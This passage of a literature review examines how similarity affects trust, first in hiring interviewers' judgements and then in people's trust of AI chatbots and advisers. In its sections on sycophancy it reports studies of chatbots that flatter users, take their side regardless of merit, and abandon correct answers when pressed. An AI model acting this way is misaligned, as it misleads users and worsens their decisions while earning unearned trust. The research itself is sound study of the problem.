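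In both accounts, the recruiter ends up believing that the similar candidate will perform well. The accounts differ only on whether liking comes first. Barragán Díaz and colleagues measured liking partly with the statement "I'd feel good working with this person", which someone might agree with because they expect the person to be good at the job. Barragán Díaz and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the job. When the job was undesirable, having a personal detail in common with a candidate made students feel less similar to that candidate. The samples were small, and none of the participants was hiring for a real job.

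If similarity makes a candidate seem competent, it would help to know whether other interviewers see the same competence. Barrick, Swider and Stewart (2010), in *Initial evaluations in the interview*, studied internship candidates whose interviews began with small talk. Levashina and colleagues identify small talk as a possible source of bias because interviewers may form impressions from information unrelated to the job. First impressions formed during the small talk correlated at 0.42 with interviewers' ratings and at 0.22 with internship offers.

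Candidates also met other interviewers, including one who skipped the small talk. The first interviewer's initial impression of a candidate's competence helped predict the other interviewers' evaluations, explaining 5% of the variation beyond what liking and similarity explained. How much the first interviewer liked the candidate or felt similar to them did not significantly predict those evaluations.

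We would expect this if the impression of competence reflected something about the candidate, while the feeling of similarity reflected the particular pairing of interviewer and candidate. Several interviewers can still make the same mistake, for instance by taking a confident voice for ability, and Barrick and colleagues compared impressions with other interviewers' ratings and job offers rather than with later job performance. The result still counts against similarity as a guide to ability, because if the candidates who resembled the first interviewer had been better, other interviewers should have rated them more highly too.

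### Examiners who know some subjects better than others

Employers can also hire people like themselves without liking them more or overrating them. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga studied the exams for becoming a judge or prosecutor in Spain between 2003 and 2007. After a multiple-choice test, candidates must pass two oral exams, the first mainly on civil and criminal law and the second on subjects such as procedural and commercial law. A lottery based on surnames decides which committee examines each candidate, so differences between committees' choices cannot come from differences in who applied to them. The study covers 27 committees and 9,299 candidates who had passed the multiple-choice test.

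Committees with more specialists in civil and criminal law were stricter in the first oral exam. An increase of one standard deviation in a committee's expertise lowered marks by 0.25 points out of 25. The candidates these committees eventually passed had scored 0.42 points out of 100 higher on the written test, which mostly covers the same subjects. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the examiners' age, sex and experience. In the version published in 2012, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga report that candidates who excel in the same areas as their examiners are significantly more likely to succeed.

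Their explanation does not require favouritism. An examiner who knows criminal law can reliably tell a strong answer from a weak one, so it makes sense for her to set a high bar in that subject. In a subject she knows less well, a poor mark may be her own mistake, and a high bar would turn away many good candidates, so she should be more lenient. The candidates she passes therefore tend to share her strength in criminal law. The researchers acknowledge that examiners might instead value their own field more highly, and that the data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

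### How well interviews predict performance

None of these studies of similarity followed candidates into the job, so they cannot show whether interviewers who favoured similar people chose badly. Research on criterion validity compares interviewers' ratings with later job performance. It generally does not record how similar the interviewer and candidate were, but it can show how well an interviewer's impression predicts performance.

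*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined 245 correlations from studies of 86,311 people. Across all the studies with job performance ratings, criterion validity, or how well interviews predicted those ratings, was 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones. A well-known 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter gave figures of 0.51 and 0.38, taken only from the studies in which supervisors had rated performance specifically for research.

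These figures are much higher than the observed correlations because they include two adjustments. The first corrects for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, which makes any predictor look worse than it is. The second corrects for *range restriction*. Employees usually vary less than applicants because the employer has already rejected the weakest, and a narrower range lowers the correlation.

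| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted for unreliable performance ratings | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Also adjusted for range restriction (the earlier estimate) | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Revised estimate by Sackett and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that the second adjustment was usually too large. Researchers calculated it from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, then applied it to every study. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had not chosen using the new test or interview, so range restriction was probably slight. Sackett and colleagues dropped the adjustment where they saw no sound basis for it and added newer data, in which unstructured interviews did particularly badly.

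The revised figures make structured interviews the best single predictor of job performance among those compared, ahead of tests of job knowledge and general mental ability. If ratings and performance are both normally distributed, a validity of 0.42 means that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen candidates will perform better about 64% of the time. With a validity of 0.19, the figure is 56%, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Validity varies widely between settings. Structured interviews have a validity above 0.18 in about nine settings out of ten, while unstructured interviews have no predictive value in about one in ten.

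A newer meta-analysis, Wingate, Bourdage and Steel's *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (2025), is less favourable to structured interviews. It examined how well interviews predict different aspects of performance. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), it found that interviews explain only 9% of the variation in job performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, and that both structured and unstructured interviews have low accuracy.

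Structure changes interviews in several ways, so like-me bias may not explain the gap in validity between structured and unstructured interviews. For example, structure makes questions more relevant to the job and ratings more consistent, which would raise validity even if no interviewer favoured similar candidates.

### Confidence in uninformative interviews

Interviewers tend to trust their interviews anyway. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict the semester grades of two other students. Participants had useful background information, including earlier grades, and also held an unstructured interview with one of the two. In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly chose answers using a random system.

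Participants still formed impressions from the random answers, and on average they reported getting to know these interviewees slightly better than participants who had conducted honest interviews did. Interviews made predictions worse by distracting participants from the earlier grades. Watching a random interview instead of conducting it hardly helped, so the problem was not just that participants had asked poor questions. In another study, Dana and colleagues found that people would rather base a prediction on a random interview than on no interview.

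The experiments did not vary similarity, but they suggest how it could influence interviewers. An interviewer who can make a coherent story out of random answers can surely make one out of a shared hometown or a familiar turn of phrase, and the story will feel like knowledge of the candidate.

### From candidates to machines

A doctor who tries out an AI adviser by chatting with it is holding an unstructured interview. She chooses the questions as she goes, has no scoring guide and may come away feeling that she knows the system. If people can form confident impressions from random answers, they can certainly form them from fluent ones. If she feels that the adviser thinks as she does, she will probably expect it to perform well, as the interviewers in García and colleagues' study did. A colleague who thinks differently might not expect this.

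Her own expertise could also lead her to choose the wrong adviser. Suppose she knows a great deal about cardiology and little about dermatology. Like the Spanish examiners, she will reject advisers for their mistakes in the subject she knows but miss their mistakes in the other. Even if she judges every system fairly, she may end up with one that is strong in cardiology, where she needs the least help.

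The reassuring results on race and sex are harder to apply to AI systems, which have neither, although a developer can give a system a name and voice that suggest both. A system is more likely to resemble a user in its opinions, decisions or reasons, which the two large interview studies did not examine. An interviewer may also have a fair reason to prefer a candidate they get on with, since the two might work together for years, but that reason is much weaker for software that reads scans.

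Employers rely on interviews partly because they cannot watch every candidate do the job many times before hiring one. A hospital can come close to this by testing an AI adviser on a thousand past cases with known outcomes. It can also change the adviser's tone and run the same cases again, whereas an employer cannot repeat an interview with the candidate's personality changed. The past cases need to resemble the ones the adviser will handle, and their outcomes must not simply record what the doctor decided at the time.

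## AI systems that share a user's personality, style or opinions

In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the participants who overrated like-minded sources thought those sources were people. Since at least 2000, researchers have also studied how people respond to similarity when they know the source is a machine, at first by giving computers personalities.

Early studies conflicted on whether users prefer a system whose personality matches their own. According to Rahman and Desai's *Vibe Check* (2026), Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee found that extroverted users preferred an extroverted computer voice, and that users liked a system more and thought it performed better when its personality matched theirs. The effect was weaker when the system communicated in text. Isbister and Nass found instead that users preferred an on-screen character whose personality complemented, rather than matched,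 their own. Later results were also mixed. In one study, customers were more willing to buy from a service chatbot that was about as extroverted as they were, but another study found no benefit from matching a health assistant's personality to the user's.

### Personality and opinions compared

Maximilian Eder, Clemens Lechner and Maurice Jakesch tested personality and opinions together in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Each participant completed a personality questionnaire and gave their opinion on one of five topics, such as whether the rich should pay more tax or whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment. They then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had instructed the model to behave like an extrovert or an introvert and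 to argue for or against the proposition. They chose both at random, so chance decided whether it agreed with the participant. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

| Rating | Effect of matching opinions | Effect of matching personality |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.218 | −0.069 |
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Satisfaction | 0.156 | −0.045 |

These coefficients are standardised, so the first means that trust rises by about a fifth of a standard deviation when agreement rises by one standard deviation. Shared opinions raised all three ratings, while a shared personality had little effect and, if anything, lowered them.

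The slight negative effect of personality comes from the introverts, who did not want a chatbot that matched their personality. Extroverts and introverts rated the extroverted chatbot about equally, but introverts rated the introverted one lower than extroverts did on trust, competence, warmth and satisfaction. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner, and that people have become used to outgoing chatbots and now expect them.

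Rahman and Desai's experiment seems to support similarity as a ground for trust. They had 150 people plan a trip with an assistant that expressed five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, all at a low, medium or high level. The medium assistant got the best ratings for trust, intelligence and four other qualities, although its lead over the high one was significant only for intelligence and likeability. Participants also gave better ratings when the assistant's traits were closer to their own.

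That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rahman and Desai calculated closeness from the traits of each participant and the assistant they happened to get, rather than assigning it at random. Most people score near the middle on personality questionnaires, so the medium assistant was probably the closest match for most participants. They may simply have liked an assistant that was neither cold nor gushing. Eder and colleagues' experiment is the better test of extraversion, because it was larger and its extroverted and introverted chatbots each matched some participants and not others.

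### How agreement raises ratings of competence

In Eder and colleagues' regression results, for a participant whose opinion was one point from neutral, the chatbot that agreed scored about 0.4 points higher on competence and about 0.5 points higher on trust than the one that disagreed. The chatbot's position and the participant's opinion together explain only 4% of the variation in competence ratings and 5% of the variation in trust, so most of the difference between participants' ratings had nothing to do with agreement.

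Even so, participants rated the chatbot as more competent when they already agreed with it, which is a problem for anyone who measures trust by questionnaire. They rated whether it was intelligent, capable and effective, and none of these words refers to its opinions or to how much they liked it. Every participant talked to the same underlying model, and on average it seemed equally competent whichever side it argued, so better performance does not explain the higher ratings.

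Answers to a questionnaire item on competence therefore depend partly on agreement. Controlling for these answers would hide part of agreement's effect, as it would in Marks and colleagues' data.

Participants were not necessarily being irrational, since someone who is confident that the rich should pay more tax has some reason to think well of a chatbot that argues for it. None of the five topics had a right answer, so Eder and colleagues could not compare ratings with accuracy or test whether a record of being right would have made up for disagreeing. Marks and colleagues did measure accuracy, but neither study shows how people rate something they know is a machine when it disagrees with them and is demonstrably right.

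### Seeming persuasive and changing minds

Participants also rated the chatbot about half a point more persuasive when it argued for what they already believed, but it changed their opinions less. In the regression, participants who started one point from neutral moved about 0.35 points towards a chatbot that disagreed with them and about 0.05 points towards one that agreed.

Eder and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them. Regression to the mean could explain at least part of the difference between these people and those who already agree. People who give a strong opinion on one occasion tend to give a slightly milder one the next time, because answers vary. This drift looks like persuasion if the chatbot argued against their opinion, and it offsets any persuasion if the chatbot argued for it. But the chatbot must have had some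 influence, because participants who started out neutral moved about 0.2 points towards whichever side it took.

People's ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness were a poor guide to how much it had changed their minds. The chatbot that agreed with its users got the highest ratings, although it had barely changed their views.

### Copying the user's style

A chatbot can also copy how its user writes without sharing any of the user's opinions. When two people talk, they often start to use small words such as pronouns and articles in similar ways, and pairs who do this more tend to get on better. Designers might hope a chatbot would win people over in the same way.

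In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested this with 162 Americans who each chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, software analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and gave the chatbot a style to adopt, such as casual and social. For the other half, the chatbot stayed helpful, friendly and moderately formal throughout. Participants did not know which version they had.

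Participants found the chatbot that copied their style less satisfying, less personal and less humanlike than the one with a fixed style. They even rated it less adaptive, at 3.74 out of 5 against 4.14 for the fixed one. Trust was also lower, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Brandt and Wang think that frequent changes of style made the chatbot's persona seem incoherent. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Their experiment is also a weak test of whether similarity of style helps, because the adaptive chatbot's style was not significantly closer to the user's on average than the fixed chatbot's. The match declined over time with the fixed chatbot and stayed steady with the adaptive one. Participants may have disliked how clumsily the adaptive chatbot matched their style, and a chatbot that did this more skillfully might get a better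 response.

### Agreement with and without compliments

In their experiment, Eder and colleagues fixed the chatbot's position in advance, so any agreement with users was a coincidence. A sycophantic chatbot, which tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, agrees because of what the user has just said, so its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. Users who realised this would have no reason to trust it more for agreeing. The effect of sycophancy on trust therefore depends largely on whether users realise it.

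In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested agreement and flattery separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced overview and asked for their views. One version then took the participant's side, while another went on giving both sides. Each version came in two tones, one full of praise and the other neutral and professional. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, answering questions such as whether it was pretending in order to please its users.

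| Perceived authenticity | Takes the user's side | Gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic on its own but less authentic when combined with praise. Many people who got both agreement and praise were suspicious, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A participant who used the neutral version, which gave no praise, wrote that the chatbot was probably agreeing because he had been making good points and not because of its programming, although it had been programmed to agree.

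Praise seems to make users suspect an ulterior motive. When an AI agrees with them without praising them, they can take the agreement as a sign that their arguments are good, which most people already believe. If this is right, sycophancy raises trust most when it doesn't sound like flattery. For example, a doctor might well dismiss an AI adviser that called each of her diagnoses brilliant, but think highly of one that soberly confirmed them.

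The evidence for an effect on trust is less direct than the evidence on authenticity. Sun and Wang infer the effect from a statistical model in which agreement and praise affect authenticity, which in turn predicts trust. Participants also felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot took their side, and praise made it feel more like a social companion. Both responses were associated with higher trust, so even obvious flattery may increase trust in some ways. The difference in tone was also small, as participants rated the flattering chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary and friendly it was and the neutral one 4.81.

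### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

People have more at stake when they ask whether they have treated someone badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on such questions with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict of their own over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

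Participants trusted the agreeing chatbot more. They rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again, by about 13% in the live conversations. Cheng and colleagues measured both moral trust, which covers qualities such as integrity and truthfulness, and performance trust. Their 2025 preprint lists four items for performance trust: whether the chatbot is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. In the live conversations, agreement raised each by a little over 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7. As in Eder and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot seemed more capable because it took the user's side.

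Advice that they were in the right also made participants less willing to apologise or make amends. Half of those who received it apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with three quarters of those who received critical advice.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. Warm, humanlike wording did not change how much the advice swayed participants' view of the conflict. It did reduce the extra moral trust participants placed in replies that agreed with them, though this effect was barely significant. The reduction fits Sun and Wang's finding that friendliness and agreement together look suspicious. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI system than when they thought a person had written it, but agreement swayed them just as much in both cases.

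Participants did not seem to realise that the chatbot was simply taking their side. They described it with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as participants who had received critical advice described theirs that way. Those who thought their agreeing chatbot more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, an important gap that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They compared a chatbot that approved of the user's behaviour with one that condemned it, so the difference in trust could arise because people reward approval, punish criticism, or both. It is also hard to say who was right in the conflicts discussed in the live conversations, since the chatbot received only one side's account.

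### Does flattery add trust, or does disagreement cost it?

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini in four settings: one that prioritised accuracy over agreement, the default with no special instructions, one that was mildly sycophantic and one that was strongly sycophantic. In automated tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. By the end, 82% of answers were correct in the accurate setting, 60% in the default, 45% in the mildly sycophantic setting and 9% in the strongly sycophantic one. On general knowledge questions without any pressure, all four scored about the same.

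Two hundred people then talked with one of the four about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They trusted the accurate setting less than the default (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Neither sycophantic setting did significantly better than the default on any of these ratings.

On this evidence, disagreement lowers trust in a chatbot more than additional flattery raises it. But the default chatbot already leaned toward the user's opinion, matching it in 72% to 80% of cases in tests where a model that ignored the opinion would match it half the time. People may already get about as much agreement as they want from an ordinary chatbot, in which case a more sycophantic one would gain little extra trust.

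Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in one set of tasks and trust in another, and nobody in the policy discussions saw the chatbot give a wrong answer. The results therefore do not show that participants preferred a less accurate chatbot. The accurate setting may also have sounded blunter, despite instructions to stay respectful, so Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people minded the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. The difference matters in practice because a developer can soften a chatbot's wording without making it less accurate.

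### When users see through it

People can recognise strong sycophancy, but they do not always trust a chatbot less for it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. The scale covers uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. Correlations between its parts and trust ranged from about −0.3 to 0.25, so some aspects of sycophancy go with distrust and others with trust.

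Repeated use may help people notice that a chatbot agrees with everything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines comments from ChatGPT users. Some felt that its feedback became meaningless once they realised it would validate any position. Others, including some who used ChatGPT for emotional support, still valued the validation and may not have been looking for accuracy.

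Most of these experiments consist of one short conversation, which gives participants no such chance to compare. They may therefore exaggerate how much people trust a sycophantic chatbot in the long run. They could also underestimate it, if people who enjoy being agreed with keep coming back and never test the chatbot with a bad idea.

Some sycophancy is hard to detect because the chatbot says nothing false. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants used examples to try to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they had to be even. A participant with a narrower guess, such as multiples of four, would learn nothing from examples that fitted the guess, since they would all fit the real rule too. Every example was correct, and there were no compliments to make participants suspicious. Among participants who saw random even numbers,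 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the participant's guess.

Warning users about sycophancy does not seem to protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them. An evaluator who saw trust ratings fall after adding a label might wrongly conclude that users had become more careful.

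Users may not recognize sycophancy even on tasks with right answers, where a sycophantic chatbot's advice can visibly fail. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had novices work on a technical problem with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They felt that they improved more with the less sycophantic one and that it offered more alternative ideas, but they tended to attribute the difference to the task or to how they had worded their questions. One participant put a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, which replied that the real problem was overfitting, meaning that the participant's model had learned the quirks of its training data. The participant still believed the theory and rated the chatbot low on reliability.

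## AI systems that decide, err or reason as the user does

When a chatbot decides, errs or reasons as the user does, the similarity can affect the quality of its help as well as the user's trust, because its decisions, errors and reasons bear on the task. Its personality, style and political opinions usually have little to do with the task.

### Advisers that make human mistakes

Two equally accurate advisers can make very different mistakes. One might fail on cases that most people find hard, and the other on cases they find easy. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) compared how people respond to each kind of adviser.

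To find out where people go wrong, the researchers first asked 305 Americans to predict one of three things: whether the person in a photograph was over 21, whether a criminal defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Each participant judged 50 cases. The researchers then made artificial advisers by reversing some of the correct answers. The "human-like" adviser was wrong where people were most often wrong, the "unlike" adviser was wrong where people were nearly always right, and the "random" adviser could be wrong on any case. All three were equally accurate. In one version they were as accurate as a majority vote among the first participants (60% to 76%, depending on the task), and in another they were right 84% of the time.

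Another 596 people each worked through 50 cases with one adviser. For each case they gave an answer, saw the adviser's answer and then gave a final one. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right. They got no feedback on the last 25, but gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

Participants thought the human-like adviser was right about 6 percentage points more often than the unlike one. They rated it 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable on five-point scales. Most of the gap in perceived accuracy arose because participants marked the unlike adviser down. They rated the human-like adviser significantly higher than the random one only on predictability. Participants had seen which answers were wrong, so they seem to have counted a mistake that hardly anyone would make more heavily than one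 they might have made themselves.

Participants also took opposing advice more often when it came from the human-like adviser. But the less human-like adviser changed more decisions, because it disagreed with participants more than twice as often.

| Out of 100 decisions | Human-like errors | Random errors | Unlike errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser contradicts the participant's first answer | 26 | 44 | 57 |
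| Participant switches to the adviser's answer | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Share of opposing advice taken | 43% | 31% | 26% |

The unlike adviser also raised participants' accuracy slightly more, although the analysis was exploratory and the result only just statistically significant. It was right about the hard cases, where participants most needed help, while the human-like adviser was wrong about the same cases as they were. On easy cases, the human-like adviser corrected the few participants who had made mistakes, while the unlike adviser led some participants away from a right answer. Even so, participants left much of the unlike adviser's help unused. Their accuracy fell further below what they could have reached by accepting all of the good advice and none of the bad than it did with the human-like adviser.

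Participants took about 47% of the human-like adviser's opposing advice when it was correct and 34% when it was wrong, according to the regression estimates. For the unlike adviser, the figures were 36% and 12%. The unlike adviser's bad advice was probably easy to spot because it concerned cases that nearly everyone gets right. The human-like adviser erred on the cases where participants were least able to catch its mistakes.

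People might also switch to a human-like adviser's answer because they are unsure of their own, which would make them readier to switch whoever was advising them and has little to do with trust. In the less accurate version, the human-like adviser in effect gave the answer that most people in the first study had given, so it contradicted participants mainly when they had departed from the majority, perhaps because they were careless or unsure. The unlike adviser often contradicted participants who agreed with nearly everybody else and felt confident. The statistical model allows for some cases being harder than others, but not for how sure each participant was of a particular answer.

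### Judging a model by how often it agrees

Lu and Yin (2021) avoided this problem in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* by varying how often a model agreed with people in one set of cases, then measuring reliance in another set, where everyone saw the same advice.

In Lu and Yin's first experiment, 301 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates. For each of the first 20 cases, people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80% had given the same answer. The majority's answer was wrong in 6 of these cases. The model matched the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20 cases, depending on the condition, but it was right on 14 in every condition. Lu and Yin kept its accuracy constant by having it contradict equal numbers of right and wrong majority answers. Participants never learned which predictions were right.

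Participants who had seen more agreement thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable, and said they trusted it more. They also relied on it more in the next ten cases, which Lu and Yin had chosen because people felt unsure about them. When the model contradicted their first answer, those who had seen the most agreement switched more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. This was true whether the model was right or wrong.

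Lu and Yin describe this as a rule of thumb in which people who don't know how good a model is treat their own confident answers as correct and judge the model against them. The rule worked badly in this experiment because the model that agreed with every confident answer also repeated six confident mistakes.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants how accurate the model had been in the first 20 cases. It had been right on either 50% or 80% of them, and had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80%. Reliance now depended on accuracy, and agreement had no significant effect overall. When the model was 80% accurate, people who had often disagreed with it relied on it slightly more, if anything, than people who had usually agreed. Lu and Yin suggest that those who had often disagreed began to doubt their own ability, which is sensible after learning that the model was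 usually right.

In the questionnaire, participants who knew that the model was 80% accurate still rated it as more competent, reliable and understandable if it had usually agreed with them, even though they did not follow it any more often.

A single accuracy figure ended the effect of agreement on reliance. A hospital that wants doctors to judge an adviser by its competence could start by telling them how often it is right. But Lu and Yin point out that a figure based on a few cases may be a poor guide to later ones, and that people may rely on it too heavily.

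A third experiment, in which 402 participants received no information about the model's accuracy, examined how sure they were when they agreed or disagreed with it. Disagreement on cases where they felt sure reduced their reliance on the model only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases on which they agreed. People who feel unsure about most cases may therefore rely on a model just as much after it contradicts one of the few things they do know. This result is less secure than the others because Lu and Yin had to exclude nearly a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

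### A weaker effect on hard cases

Later experiments have not consistently found that agreement increases reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested within three years. The researchers switched between two equally accurate models (66%) that gave different predictions for some hard cases, so that the advice matched a participant's answer on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Only some participants learned the true outcomes.

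Participants then judged another 15 cases with advice from one of the models. There was no clear evidence that those who had seen the most agreement relied on it more than those who had seen the least. People who had seen agreement on five hard cases instead of one showed signs of relying on it more, but only if they had received no feedback, and agreement on nine cases did not increase reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may see a model that always agrees as redundant and one that rarely agrees as prone to error.

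The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. In Lu and Yin's experiments, the model contradicted people about things they felt sure of, so they could easily conclude that it was wrong. In the experiments by Fogliato and colleagues, the model disagreed with people on hard cases, and participants without a firm view have less reason to blame the model. Fogliato and colleagues had also told participants that the model was well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gave matched how often people were rearrested. Participants may therefore have known enough about the model's quality not to need the rule of thumb.

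Agreement with the model made participants more confident in their own predictions when they got no feedback. Those the model agreed with on five hard cases rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those it agreed with on one. Yet participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so the model often agreed with a wrong prediction. A doctor whose AI adviser agreed with them in this way might become less willing to order another test.

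### Systems that copy behaviour or values

*The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance* (2022) describes a field experiment in which people were more likely to accept advice from a decision support system built to behave like them. This is useful to a company whose staff ignore good software, but people who accept more advice do not necessarily make better decisions.

Competence is hard to define for decisions that have no agreed right answer. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide who should receive a kidney. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from an AI whose ethical values resembled theirs, and some had advice from an AI whose values did not.

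The results resemble those for human-like and non-human-like errors. The AI with different values had more effect on decisions overall, but when the AI disagreed with participants, they changed their minds more often if its values were similar to theirs. This effect came from the values displayed in the AI's recommendations and was not explained by how similar participants perceived the AI to be. People may therefore respond to similarities that they would not report in a questionnaire.

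Again, people may disagree with the two advisers about different cases. An AI that shares someone's values will probably disagree with them mostly about close calls, where they would more easily adopt anybody's answer. The dilemmas have no right answer, so we can't say whether either AI improved the decisions.

Shared priorities might matter more when the stakes are high. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a robot that advises someone searching a series of sites for threats. At each site, the person can send in a second, armoured robot for protection, but this takes longer. How much time the person will give up for safety depends on their values, and the advising robot may weigh the two differently.

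In simulations, a mismatch between the robot's priorities and the person's damaged trust only when threats were common. Bhat and colleagues then ran a study with people in a high-risk setting, some of whom had a robot that estimated their priorities from their choices and adapted to match. When the robot started with a poor estimate, adapting increased people's trust in it and how well they thought it performed.

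The simulation's result follows partly from its design, because simulated users count a recommendation as successful if it does at least as well as the alternative by their own weighting of safety and time. This standard is reasonable when values are at issue, but it makes similarity to the user part of the definition of good performance. Matching values still did not guarantee trust. When the user and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low. The robot planned for likely events, but users judged it by the actual outcome, so time spent on protection seemed wasted when a site turned out to be empty.

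### When alignment improves decisions

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied whether alignment between an AI's confidence and the user's can help people decide better, as well as whether it makes them follow advice. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the likelihood that a patient has pneumonia. This alignment requires that if both become more confident that the patient has it, pneumonia does not become less likely. The more often and the more severely this rule is broken, the harder it is for the doctor to combine the two estimates sensibly.

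The researchers measure the worst failure with the *maximum alignment error*. Let H be the person's confidence in an outcome, A the AI's confidence, and Y = 1 the event that the outcome occurs. The error is the largest value of

P(Y = 1 | A = a, H = h) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′, H = h′)

for any levels of confidence where h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′. For example, pneumonia might turn out to be present in 60% of patients for whom the doctor and the AI are both 50% confident, but in only 40% of those for whom both are 70% confident. The error would then be at least 0.2.

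About 400 people played a card game in one of four groups, and another 302 supplied data for adjusting the AI. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The three main groups had the same, perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards the players saw.

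Players whose first guess was not the best one available were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it in the two better-aligned groups. In the fourth group, the researchers adjusted the AI's probabilities to fit players' confidence better, which also helped, but only by about 2 points.

These results do not favour an AI that thinks like its user. In the worst-aligned group, the game biased the visible cards towards the AI's estimate. When that estimate was too low or too high, the cards tended to mislead the player in the same direction, so the player and the AI could not correct each other. Players in the better-aligned groups disagreed with the AI more often, which gave them more chances to improve a poor guess. "Alignment" here means that two sources of confidence can be combined, which is compatible with frequent disagreement.

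### Shared reasons and opposite advice

A system can also share a person's reasons without sharing their decision, as in the earlier example of a parent offered a promotion. Park and colleagues tested which kind of adviser people want. They had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a questionnaire about their values, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other.

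In one, the user must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. If a participant's answers ranked caring for people close to them above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that fit the participant's values. As in the promotion example, one adviser matched both the participant's values and that decision, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the values. Participants read all three replies and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

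Participants most often chose the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended against the decision they favoured (40%). The adviser that matched both their values and their favoured decision got 31% of choices, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may ask for advice partly to hear an alternative, and may welcome one that starts from what they care about.

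The experiment does not establish that this is an exception to the general preference for agreement, because the researchers inferred participants' favoured decisions from a general questionnaire instead of asking them what they would do. Someone who cares deeply about friends could still think that the presentation should come first this time, and the adviser labelled as recommending the opposite decision would then have agreed with them completely. The preference was also stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success, so it may depend on the particular dilemmas and replies.

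Participants then imagined using the same advisers for new tasks. For six of these, including answering an apology, giving money to charity and screening job candidates, they said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. They also chose whether to let an adviser draft replies to messages from friends. They would be able to edit the drafts before sending them.

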